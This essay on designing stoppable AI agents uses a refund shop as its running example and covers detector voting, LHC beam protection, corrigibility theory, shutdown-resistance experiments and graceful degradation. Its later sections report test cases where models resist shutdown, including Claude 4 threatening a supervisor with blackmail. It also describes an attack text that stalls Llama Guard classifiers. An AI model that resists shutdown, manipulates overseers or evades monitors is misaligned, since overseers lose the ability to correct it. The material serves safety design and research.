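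Suppose the refund shop's fraud filter breaks for 118 minutes. If the shop fails closed, about 820 refunds go out two hours late, which costs $82 at 10 cents of lost goodwill each. If it fails open and fraud stays at 1 request in 10,000, the expected loss is $8 at $100 per fraudulent refund, so failing open looks ten times cheaper.

Fraud may rise while the filter is down, though, because a fraudster who caused the failure could send dozens of claims. A single fraudulent claim costs more than all the delays together, so the shop should base its choice on how much fraud could arrive during the outage rather than on the normal rate.

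The answer also depends on what the agent does:

| Task | Better default | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying a large refund | Closed | A short delay costs little, and the money may be impossible to recover |
| Answering questions that could help someone make a biological weapon | Closed | One missed stop could be catastrophic |
| Telling customers the shop's opening hours | Open | A bad answer does little harm |
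| Passing an urgent message to a nurse | Open | A delay could be fatal, and the nurse will read the message anyway |

Limits make failing open less risky. If the shop allows at most 50 refunds per outage, each under $20, it can lose less than $1,000 each time. It should also record these refunds and check them once the filter is back.

Failing closed is less disruptive if it affects only the request that caused the trouble. When a check exceeds its time limit, the shop's software can cancel it, hold that refund for staff and move on to the next request. An attacker's document then blocks the tasks that involve it, but it can't occupy the guard for five minutes at a time. Retrying a timed-out check makes sense when the fault is brief, but during an attack it only adds to the guard's load.

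### Voting among detectors

Protection systems in factories and power plants can also cause unnecessary shutdowns, which engineers call *spurious trips*. To prevent one faulty sensor from stopping the plant, engineers often install several and require a certain number to agree before the system shuts it down.

Suppose a detector misses 5% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe cases. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, combining them gives these results:

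| Arrangement | Stops when | Dangers missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector | It raises an alarm | 5% | 1% |
| One of two | Either raises an alarm | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Two of two | Both raise an alarm | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | At least two raise an alarm | 0.73% | 0.03% |

One-of-two misses a danger only if both detectors miss it, which happens in 0.05² = 0.25% of cases, but a false alarm from either one stops the plant. Two-of-two stops the plant falsely only if both detectors give a false alarm, but it misses a danger if either detector does. Two-of-three misses a danger when at least two detectors miss it. If each detector has a miss rate of m, the probability of this is 3m²(1 − m) + m³, or 0.73%. The same formula gives the probability of a false shutdown when m is replaced with each detector's false alarm rate.

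Two-of-three is better than a single detector on both measures. If the refund shop used three filters this way, it would wrongly stop about 3 of 10,000 honest requests a day instead of 100.

Voting also helps when a detector breaks. If the shop counts a broken filter as a vote to stop, the other two work as a one-of-two system, and false alarms rise to about 2%. If it counts the broken filter as a vote to continue, they work as a two-of-two system and miss almost 10% of dangers. Either way, the shop can keep paying refunds while someone repairs the filter. An attack that stalls one filter would not delay the vote either, as long as the other two agree.

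The shop has to pay for three checks on every request. For a $20 refund, that may not be worth it.

### Detectors that fail together

These figures hold only if the detectors make mistakes independently, and safety classifiers often don't. Developers may build them on the same language model, train them on similar examples and use the same definition of harm. If one classifier then mistakes a complaint about rat poison for a threat, the others probably will too.

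Suppose some of each detector's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, and the rest are independent. The two-of-three system then performs as follows:

| Share of errors with a common cause | Dangers missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.73% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.51% |
| All | 5% | 1% |

When the filters share only 10% of their errors, false alarms are already four times as frequent. If they share all their errors, the three filters the shop pays for perform no better than one.

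Attacks make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues developed text against Llama Guard 3, then tried it on other models. It made Llama Guard 2, a close relative, block 65.8% of harmless requests, but GPT-4o blocked only 0.7%. If the three models decided by majority vote, and each reacted independently to a given request, the attack would still block about 65% of requests. If the shop replaced Llama Guard 2 with a model as unaffected as GPT-4o, that share would fall to between 1% and 2%.

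Buying guards from different companies may not be enough, since the stalling attack worked on models from several companies. One of the three guards could be an ordinary program that applies fixed rules, such as a refund limit. It would catch fewer kinds of fraud than a language model, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes, and nobody can stall it with a long document.

Redundant controls in ordinary machinery can also fail together. A Google Cloud data centre in Britain had two controllers to start its backup generators in a power cut. In October 2026, the site was running on one of its two main power lines because staff had disconnected the other for repairs. When the working line failed, both controllers detected voltage on the disconnected one, so neither started the generators. The controllers ran identical logic and read the same sensors, so having a second one gave no protection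 against this mistake. The same reading also blocked the staff's attempt to switch the power remotely. The batteries ran out, and customers had problems for more than six hours.

### The Large Hadron Collider's beam dump

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, shows how engineers can build a system that stops often and still does useful work. Its magnets store about 10 gigajoules of energy, equivalent to more than two tonnes of TNT, and a stray beam can damage the machine. When something goes wrong, the protection system steers the beams out of the ring in a *beam dump*.

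*Machine Protection* (2016) reports that more than 3,600 monitors around the LHC ring detect particles escaping from the beam. If the monitors or other hardware register a failure, the interlock system requests a beam dump. According to *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016), this system has 17 controllers around the ring, and the dump can take up to about 270 microseconds, or three turns of the beam.

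A particle accelerator's interlock system fails closed, so a fault in the safeguard itself stops the machine. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016) gives the example of a disconnected cable between the interlock system and the magnets that eject the beam. The magnets must then fire, and operation must stop. This default is sensible because ejecting the beam unnecessarily loses running time, while failing to eject it when necessary could wreck equipment.

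With so many monitors, each has to be very reliable. If any one of 3,600 could trigger a dump by itself, and each raised a false alarm once in ten years, the LHC would have about one spurious dump a day. An agent whose every step passes through several filters has a similar problem, and today's classifiers are far from achieving a false-alarm rate of once in ten years.

The dump system has 15 magnets for ejecting the beam, and its design allows for one of them failing to fire, according to *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016). If each magnet independently failed once in 1,000 attempts, a dump that needed all 15 would fail about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for one that needed only 14.

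If the dump system's own power, cooling or vacuum begins to fail, the LHC also dumps the beam while it can still do so cleanly. Likewise, if the database that records the refund agent's payments starts to fail, the shop should drain the agent while the database can still record them.

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, argues that this kind of protection can increase how much a machine does. Operators who trust the beam dump can run more intense beams than they otherwise would. Similarly, a shop with a reliable way to stop bad payments might let its agent handle larger refunds. Sakharov acknowledges that safety limits also affect schedules and how often the equipment is available.

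The comparison has limits, because an accelerator's protection system measures physical quantities such as current and temperature, while a safety classifier has to interpret requests. The LHC's designers are also advised not to rely on complex software or the general computer network for critical protection, and a language model that guards an agent through an API depends on both. Engineers can misjudge the danger even with physical measurements. In 2008, an electrical fault at the LHC released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, much faster than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis.

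The LHC's engineers also plan for people wanting to switch safeguards off. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* advises designers to track *masking*, which means setting the system to ignore a particular interlock, and to carefully analyze every action the protection system takes, including each beam dump. An AI agent's operator can't study thousands of blocked requests a day as closely, but it could review a sample and record who disabled which filter and when they turned it back on.

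## Why an agent should accept being stopped, and what uptime targets do to that

A capable agent might find a way around its own off switch, and research on *corrigibility* looks for ways to build agents that have no reason to try. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not work against them. Uptime targets reward keeping an agent running. If a company trains the agent on such a target, the agent may learn to treat every stop as a loss.

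### How a goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected *utility*, a number that measures how well an outcome meets its goal. For almost any goal, such an agent can achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. If a refund agent's only goal is to pay as many valid refunds as possible, pausing it for an hour means it pays about 400 fewer.

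An agent that knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal would still judge a correction by its current goal, and by that standard the correction is a mistake. It might even have a reason to hide that the two goals differ.

Soares and colleagues set five requirements for a solution. The agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button. It should not try to prevent or cause the press. It should build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands. Within these limits, it should pursue its normal goal. Nayebi (2026) calls corrigibility a more "universally neutral" target than human values, because developers can aim for it without first specifying everything people care about.

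Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button would look for kinds of manipulation that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread.

Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that an agent can have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes may outweigh the benefit of running longer. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that what most possible goals would favour is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. But caring about people may not be enough if the agent is wrong about what is good for them. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

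The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that single-mindedly pursues a badly specified goal, and weaker for today's language models, whose training includes a lot of instruction following.

### Why indifference is hard to build

If an agent has reasons to avoid shutdown, its designers could try rewarding it for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose an agent expects 100 points for finishing its work, and there is a 50% chance someone presses the shutdown button. The agent could change that chance to 10% or 90% by giving up 10 points of work. The table shows its expected score.

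| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 75 | 86 | 54 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 150 | 125 | 96 | 144 |

An agent that is rewarded for being stopped leaves its stop button alone only when that reward is close to what it would have earned by working. If the reward is too low, the agent tries to keep people from pressing the button. A reward that is too high may be more dangerous, because an agent that can't reach the button itself might do something harmful to get people to press it.

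The right reward also changes as the work goes well or badly. Soares and colleagues therefore examine *utility indifference*, a technique from their co-author Stuart Armstrong that keeps adjusting the reward so that the two outcomes stay equal. For each action a that the agent could take before the button is pressed or left alone, the adjustment is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a],

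where U_N is the agent's normal utility, U_S is its utility from shutting down properly, and E stands for the expected value. The agent then obeys the button and won't give up any work to change the chance of a press. But it can still go wrong in two ways.

One problem with making an agent indifferent to its stop button is that the agent can "manage the news". Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. Indifference gives the agent that same score when the button is pressed, so it builds the arm because it then expects 10 points either way.

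The other problem concerns subagents, including any machines the agent sets to work. The adjustment compensates the agent for anything it loses by shutting down badly, so if it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machinery stops when told. A refund agent with this flaw might pause on command while its helper programs kept paying refunds. To guard against that, the shop itself could control every helper's access to the payment system.

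Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might solve the coin problem, but consider the subagent problem harder. Armstrong's version avoids it, though it makes agents take bad gambles. *Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which indifference works, including that people stay vigilant and can still shut down any subagents. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version that calculates the compensation only once the agent has reached the button, which can leave the agent with a reason to avoid reaching it. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), researchers have made little progress since 2015 on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

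### Interruptions that do not distort learning

An agent can learn from experience to avoid its off switch without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Outdoor jobs therefore earn only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

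Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of as part of its environment. The agent should learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on the learning method. *Q-learning* estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next, whatever it actually does. Forced stops therefore don't affect what the agent eventually learns, as long as it still explores enough. *Sarsa*, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so forced stops do affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong show how to modify Sarsa to remove this problem.

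"Safely Interruptible Agents" raises doubts about whether every learning method can easily be modified so that an agent does not learn to resist being stopped. One possible exception is policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly. Many of the reinforcement learning methods that developers use on language models are of this type, so the paper's proofs may not apply to the agents that companies now deploy.

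Acting as if it will never be interrupted also has a practical drawback, because the agent won't prepare for an interruption it knows is coming. Orseau and Armstrong leave this as an open problem. In their example, an owner stops a robot every night at 2 a.m. and wants it both to accept the stop and to put its work in order beforehand. The refund shop can get around this by having its own software stop sending the agent new work and let it finish its current work before planned maintenance.

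### Agents with no preference about how long they run

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) extended the results of Soares and colleagues to agents that don't maximise expected utility. An agent with enough preferences between outcomes to be useful will often prefer that someone press its shutdown button, or that no one does, and will act on that preference. Patience makes this worse, because a patient agent will give up more now to influence whether someone presses the button later. Long tasks require patience, so the agents best suited to them may be the hardest to keep stoppable.

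Thorstad replies that Thornley's result describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. A dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop gives an agent new evidence that carrying on could be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason to comply. Thornley doubts that developers can rely on training to produce agents that always do what people want, because human preferences are complex and even the engineers have little idea what goes on inside the resulting systems.

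Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a simpler property that might hold even if that training fails. The agent should prefer one course of events to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both. If the lengths differ, it should have no preference and should choose at random when it has to choose.

Such preferences are *incomplete*, but people have them too. Someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint might still be torn between pistachio and either kind of mint. For Thornley's agent, no improvement, however large, would make it prefer a longer run to a shorter one.

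In another example, an agent cares only about making paperclips and loses one if it resists shutdown. The table shows each outcome's probability and the total number of paperclips the agent makes.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent runs for one step | 1 (90%) | 0 (10%) |
| The agent runs for two steps | 3 (10%) | 2 (90%) |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because resisting yields more paperclips on average. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so the agent allows it, even though its goal is not something people want.

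Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs won't generally resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whether or not it resists, there is some chance of each length, so it doesn't face a straight choice between a short run and a long one, and it avoids giving anything up to change the odds. It might still block shutdown accidentally, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. Thornley's remedy is to have several ways of shutting it down, which is sensible for any agent.

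Thorstad's main objection is that Thornley's proposal imposes a *safety tax*, a loss of performance in exchange for safety. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested the proposal on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can reach more coins by pressing a button that lets it run for longer. An ordinary agent presses the button, but Thornley's agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, however many coins each offers.

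Thornley points out that the agent can still plan ahead. It ignores only its effect on the chance of shutdown, so if offered $1 for its user now or $3 later, it takes the $3. For a business, the loss of usefulness may be smaller than it looks on the grid, because keeping an agent running is normally the operator's job. But the operator would have to actually do that job, because the refund agent might notice that its access to the payment system was about to expire and make no effort to have it renewed.

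### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the agent unsure what people want, so that being stopped tells it something. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average.
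- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can *defer*, by proposing the action and letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least as much as the robot would get by acting immediately or switching itself off. Suppose the action has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20. Acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7, while deferring is worth 9 because the human prevents the loss. The human's decision is useful to the robot, so the robot neither disables its off switch nor switches itself off.

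This reasoning holds only if the human is competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to school shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. In the numerical example, if the human wrongly stops a quarter of the good actions, deferring is worth only 6.75, and the robot does better by acting.

The robot also has to be uncertain whether the action is good, because if it is sure, it gains nothing by asking. But if it is too uncertain, it won't know which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

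The drugging example is also a problem for this approach, because that agent is uncertain about which drug works best but not about whether it should drug people. The game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about U. A robot that could learn about U another way might disable the switch, find out for itself, and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to private information, so that designers can see when an assistant has an incentive to avoid shutdown and how much performance they would give up for more deference.

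### What happens when a stop costs the agent something

In the original game, a stopped robot loses only the value of the action it didn't take. An uptime target would add a penalty for the stop itself. The extension below is not in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

Suppose each stop costs the agent c points, as it might if the refund shop trained its agent on its own uptime figure. The human still stops every action that would do harm and no others. Deferring is now worth E[max(U, 0)] − c × P(U < 0), where P(U < 0) is the probability that the action is harmful. It beats acting only if

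E[−U | U < 0] > c.

In words, the average harm that a stop prevents must be greater than what the stop costs the agent. With the same numbers as before:

| Cost of a stop to the agent | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Better choice for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 9 | Defer |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | Defer |
| 20 | 7 | 7 | Either |
| 30 | 7 | 6 | Act |

With a penalty of 30 per stop, the agent does better by bypassing the human, even though the human is always right. The penalty above which bypassing is better falls from 20 to about 5.8 if the human also wrongly stops 10% of the good actions, because the agent is penalized for those stops too.

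Downtime costs the shop money, but the agent doesn't need to count that cost if the person who decides on stops already does. Suppose a stop costs the shop 30. A sensible manager won't order one to prevent a loss of 20, so deferring is worth 7, the same as acting. If a stop costs 5, the manager orders it when the action is harmful, and deferring is worth 8.5. As long as the manager weighs the harm against the downtime correctly, the shop never loses by having the agent defer.

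An uptime target should therefore apply to the operator, who can weigh the disruption a stop causes against the harm it prevents, and should not be part of the agent's reward. The shop can still train the agent to refuse fewer valid refunds, since the agent makes those decisions itself, but it shouldn't lower the agent's score when a person pauses it.

Leaving uptime out of the reward solves only part of the problem. If the shop rewards the agent for each completed refund, a pause still lowers its reward by preventing refunds it would have made, which is the problem Soares and colleagues started with. Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix this by deleting interrupted tasks from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if staff interrupt the agent whenever it is about to pay a fraudster and the shop deletes those cases, paying will always appear to turn out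 well in the remaining data.

An uptime target can also affect the agent indirectly. A manager with an uptime bonus may keep choosing the version of the agent that people stop least often, which may be the most reliable version or just the one best at avoiding attention. The manager may also hesitate to order a stop that the shop needs, so stops ordered for good reasons should not reduce the bonus.

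The game assumes an agent that maximises a score. A language model may not do that, even if its developer used a score to train it. The result is a reason not to create the incentive, but it doesn't predict what a particular model will do.

### Being stoppable and stopping oneself

An agent can accept every order to stop and still be unreliable because it stops too often on its own. A refund agent that pauses whenever a manager tells it to, but also halts whenever it is unsure, could be perfectly corrigible and might still leave 2,000 of its 10,000 daily requests unanswered. How often it should halt on its own is a separate question, which depends on the cost of a review and the cost of a mistake.

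Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem requires an agent to neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, because it might be good for an agent to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to a catastrophe. An agent can do that by warning people and leaving the decision to them.

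Goldstein and Robinson (2025) go much further in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposing AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers would get useful work from such a system by letting it shut down only after it had finished a task. It would have no reason to resist being switched off. It could also act as a tripwire, because if it became capable enough to escape its restrictions, it would shut itself down and so reveal that capability.

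The main objection is that the system might try to force people to shut it down. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent with too strong a desire for shutdown might deliberately cause harm to make someone press the button. If the button is easy to press, people can shut the system down before it does much damage, but only if they notice in time and shutting down is safe at that moment.

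Thornley thinks that agents that seek shutdown are unlikely to be of much use. They would be a problem for a company that has promised availability, because the shop would have an outage each time the refund agent found a shortcut to its off switch. The idea seems better suited to testing powerful new systems in a laboratory, where a sudden shutdown does little harm and could be a valuable warning.

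### The developers' written rules

Developers have also started writing down how their models should behave when people want them to stop. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken views or flawed values. Claude may disagree with an order to stop, but it should say so openly and not resist through deception or sabotage.

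Claude can also stop itself by refusing a task. The constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing, just as an idle agent would by doing nothing. But the constitution also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, because it can leave people without help they needed. Outside those few prohibitions, Claude is therefore expected to weigh that harm before refusing.

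The constitution also asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, because a half-finished action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. An agent can't always do this, since it may discover a problem, like the order with two lamps, only after it has started.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has more specific rules. It forbids a model to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as a goal of its own. When a model works with some independence, the 2025 version requires an agreed scope that includes a shutdown timer, a time or event after which the model must stop unless someone renews its permission. The Spec also treats needless refusals as a failure.

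The timer is useful to operators because the agent stops even if everyone forgets about it. But it can also cause outages. If the refund agent's permission runs out at midnight on a Saturday and nobody renews it until Monday at 9 a.m., about 14,000 requests will be waiting. The shop would need a reminder well before the deadline and a rule that the agent finishes any payment it has already begun.

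### Tests of whether models resist shutdown

Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, so researchers have tested whether models allow people to shut them down. Thorstad reviews the best-known experiments. In one, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

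In a more systematic study, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that its next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still reached later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

The researchers then added instructions to allow the shutdown. These are the results that Thorstad gives for Grok 4, which resisted most persistently:

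| Added instruction | Runs in which Grok 4 resisted |
| --- | --- |
| Comply with shutdown requests | 72% |
| Comply even if this interrupts the current task | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 2% |

The simplest of these instructions was enough to reduce resistance to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5.

Researchers disagree about what this shows. Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance can arise in some leading models and be hard to remove. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models were simply confused by conflicting instructions. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to request the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.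 A model with a strong drive to preserve itself would presumably have resisted more in that case.

Thorstad adds that the evidence comes from a single maths task that involved no significant harm, and that most of the resistance came from one model. He accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he does not accept this as good evidence that future models will resist when the result would be a catastrophe. Cullen and colleagues also consider today's agents too weak to be an immediate threat, but they worry that later ones could hide their intentions or copy themselves to other servers.

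Confusion seems the better explanation for the maths experiment, but it fits the blackmail case less well, since misunderstanding an instruction would not normally lead a model to threaten a supervisor. Both experiments tested models from 2025, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

An agent that is confused by an order to stop can be almost as bad for its operator as one that resists. If a shop's refund agent keeps paying after a manager orders a pause, because its instructions also tell it to clear the queue, the shop loses as much money as if the agent had resisted. The shop should tell the agent that an order to stop overrides its other instructions, and explain how to carry it out. The agent might still ignore an occasional order, so the shop also needs a program that can cut it off.

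## How to specify a reduced but safe service

Shutting down the refund agent leaves its customers without service, and most faults don't require a full shutdown. The shop can plan reduced levels of service in advance, so that the agent loses abilities in steps instead of all at once. Engineers call this *graceful degradation*. *Specifying Graceful Degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) proposes that designers write a family of specifications, some stricter than others. The program meets the strictest one while conditions allow, and a weaker one when they don't.

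### Four modes for the refund agent

A *state machine* is a list of the conditions a system can be in, with rules for moving between them. For an agent, each condition is a mode. The table gives four modes for the refund agent. If several triggers apply, the agent switches to the lowest mode assigned to any of them.

| | Full | Small refunds only | Draft for approval | Halted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
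| Permitted actions | Pay any valid refund | Pay refunds under $20 and draft the rest for staff | Draft every decision but pay nothing | None |
| Entry trigger | A manager restores it | A weaker model has taken over, or half the month's allowance of harmful payments is gone | The fraud filter has stopped answering, or the whole allowance is gone | The shop can't record payments, an attacker may control the agent, or a manager orders a halt |
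| Time limit for reaching it | None | 1 minute | 1 minute | 5 seconds to stop starting payments, 5 minutes to hand over |
| Promised service | A decision within 10 minutes | 10 minutes for small refunds, 24 hours for others | A decision within 3 days | An acknowledgement within 10 minutes |
| Exit condition | Any trigger to the right | The main model has worked for 30 minutes, and staff have explained any harmful payments | The filter has worked for 30 minutes, and staff have explained any harmful payments | Staff have found the cause and matched payments to orders |
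| Who can restore full service | Does not apply | Shift manager | Shift manager | Head of payments |

The $20 limit comes from the escalation rule, which requires much less certainty for small refunds than for large ones. A weaker model can often meet the 75% standard for a $20 refund.

The promises also depend on how much work the staff can do. Suppose 80% of requests are for less than $20, and five reviewers can each check a draft in a minute. Together they can handle 2,400 drafts in an eight-hour day. In small-refunds mode they receive 2,000 a day, so the shop can stay in this mode for weeks. In draft mode they receive 10,000 a day, so the backlog grows by 7,600 a day and 15,200 customers are waiting after two days. If the agent returns to full service at that point and works at about one and a half times its usual rate, it can still meet the three-day promise. The shop should therefore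 limit draft mode to two days, after which it needs more reviewers or has to give customers a new date.

Any alarm can move the agent to a lower mode, but only a named person can restore full service. An unnecessary reduction causes some delay, but restoring service too early could repeat the fault that caused the reduction. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which concerns AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure, similarly accepts high autonomy only if people can take control in time and keep authority over high-consequence decisions.

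In the halted mode, a fixed program with no language model sends the acknowledgements. The shop's software should write the handover note rather than the agent, since the agent may be what failed. For each open request, the note should record whether a payment went out, whether the payment company confirmed it, and what the customer has been told. Someone has to be there to read the note. AWS advises companies that build critical processes with AI to keep both fallback systems and staff for this purpose.

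### Promises that change with the mode

The modes can also be written in symbols, which makes gaps easier to find. In the notation below, □ means "at every moment", and ◇≤d means "at some moment within the next d minutes". The specification has three kinds of rule:

- Safety: □φ, for each safety rule φ, such as "no order has two payments". The formula does not mention the mode, so the rule holds in all four.
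- Response: □((request ∧ mode = m) → ◇≤d(m) answer(m)). When a request arrives in mode m, the customer gets the answer that m promises within its deadline, d(m).
- Switching: □(trigger(m) → ◇≤τ(m) mode ≤ m). When the trigger for mode m occurs, the agent reaches m or a lower mode within the time limit τ(m).

Removing actions from an agent can't make it break a safety rule, so the shop needs to check its payment rules only once, for full service. But the lower modes also add two actions, writing drafts and writing handover notes, which need their own checks, such as checking that a note doesn't reveal a customer's card number.

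The response rule doesn't cover mode changes while a customer is waiting. Suppose a request arrives in full mode at 9:00, and the agent drops to draft mode at 9:05. If the clock restarted at each change, a service that kept switching could delay an answer forever. It would be better to count from 9:00 and apply the longest deadline of any mode the request has been through, which here is three days.

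An agent that stayed halted forever could also satisfy every rule above, because halted mode requires only an acknowledgement. So the shop needs a limit on reduced service. It might require that 99% of each month's requests arrive while the agent is in full mode, which allows about seven hours a month in the other three modes.

### Weakening a specification by degrees

Engineers can have software build a controller directly from a specification. *Generalised Reactivity of rank 1*, or GR(1), is a form of specification that makes this practical. It consists of *assumptions* about the environment and *guarantees* about the system. Both can include starting conditions, rules for every step, and goals to reach again and again. For the recurring goals, the controller must satisfy

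(□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ) → (□◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ),

where □◇ means "again and again, for ever". In words, if the environment keeps meeting its goals A, the system keeps meeting its goals G. Software can find such a controller, or show that none exists, in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For unrestricted formulas of this type, the time can grow doubly exponentially.

The drawback is that once an assumption fails, the specification no longer requires anything of the controller. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, study how to repair a specification when this happens. One of their examples is a pump in a coal mine, with two guarantees:

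- If the water is high, the pump is on.
- If there is methane, the pump is off, because it could cause an explosion.

These guarantees are compatible only under the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they can occur together, the engineers could delete the assumption, but they would also have to delete one of the guarantees, and the software would then build a controller that keeps the pump either always on or always off. A smaller change is to weaken the first guarantee to "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump is on". The pump then works as before except when high water and methane occur together.

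Georgescu and colleagues weaken a rule by adding a condition, as with the pump, by adding an acceptable alternative, or by requiring something "eventually" instead of immediately. Software searches for the changes that keep the most of the original specification. In all five case studies, its repair was better than deleting rules.

The search also weakens assumptions as little as possible, which can be risky. For the mine pump, the repaired specification kept both original guarantees. No controller can satisfy them both when water and methane are high together, so the specification must still assume that the controller can avoid most such situations. An engineer would want to know whether that assumption holds in the real mine.

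The refund agent has a similar problem when its fraud filter fails. Suppose the shop assumes that the filter always works, and guarantees that the agent eventually pays every valid request but never pays one the filter hasn't cleared. Without that assumption, the agent can't keep both guarantees. If the shop drops the first, the agent may pay nobody, and if it drops the second, the agent pays without checking. But the shop can keep both guarantees if it assumes instead that the filter eventually recovers from every failure, because the agent can wait until it does.

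Waiting doesn't satisfy the ten-minute promise, however, so the shop has to weaken the promise to "decide within ten minutes if the filter is working, and otherwise send a draft to staff". The shop should work out this draft mode in advance, because the automated search is too slow to use during an outage. For the mine pump alone, the search covered more than 4,500 specifications.

### A simple program behind a complex one

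The lower modes could do more if a simple program handled some of the requests. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the complex one gets too close to doing something unsafe.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they can't verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or change any item. If it finishes in time, they check that its list is in order, which takes little work. If it is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person does the first sort instead of the fast program.

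An aircraft's computer can reject a steering command if a simple secondary controller couldn't recover the aircraft afterwards. This check is useful because the computer often can't tell whether the command is correct. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight software is complex, and the secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the limits that the older laws can handle.

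For the refund shop, the simple controller could be a program that pays a refund only if it is under $20, the courier has scanned the returned parcel, and the shop hasn't already paid it. The decision module can check that unreviewed payments total less than the shop could afford to lose, say $5,000, even though it can't tell whether a claim is honest.

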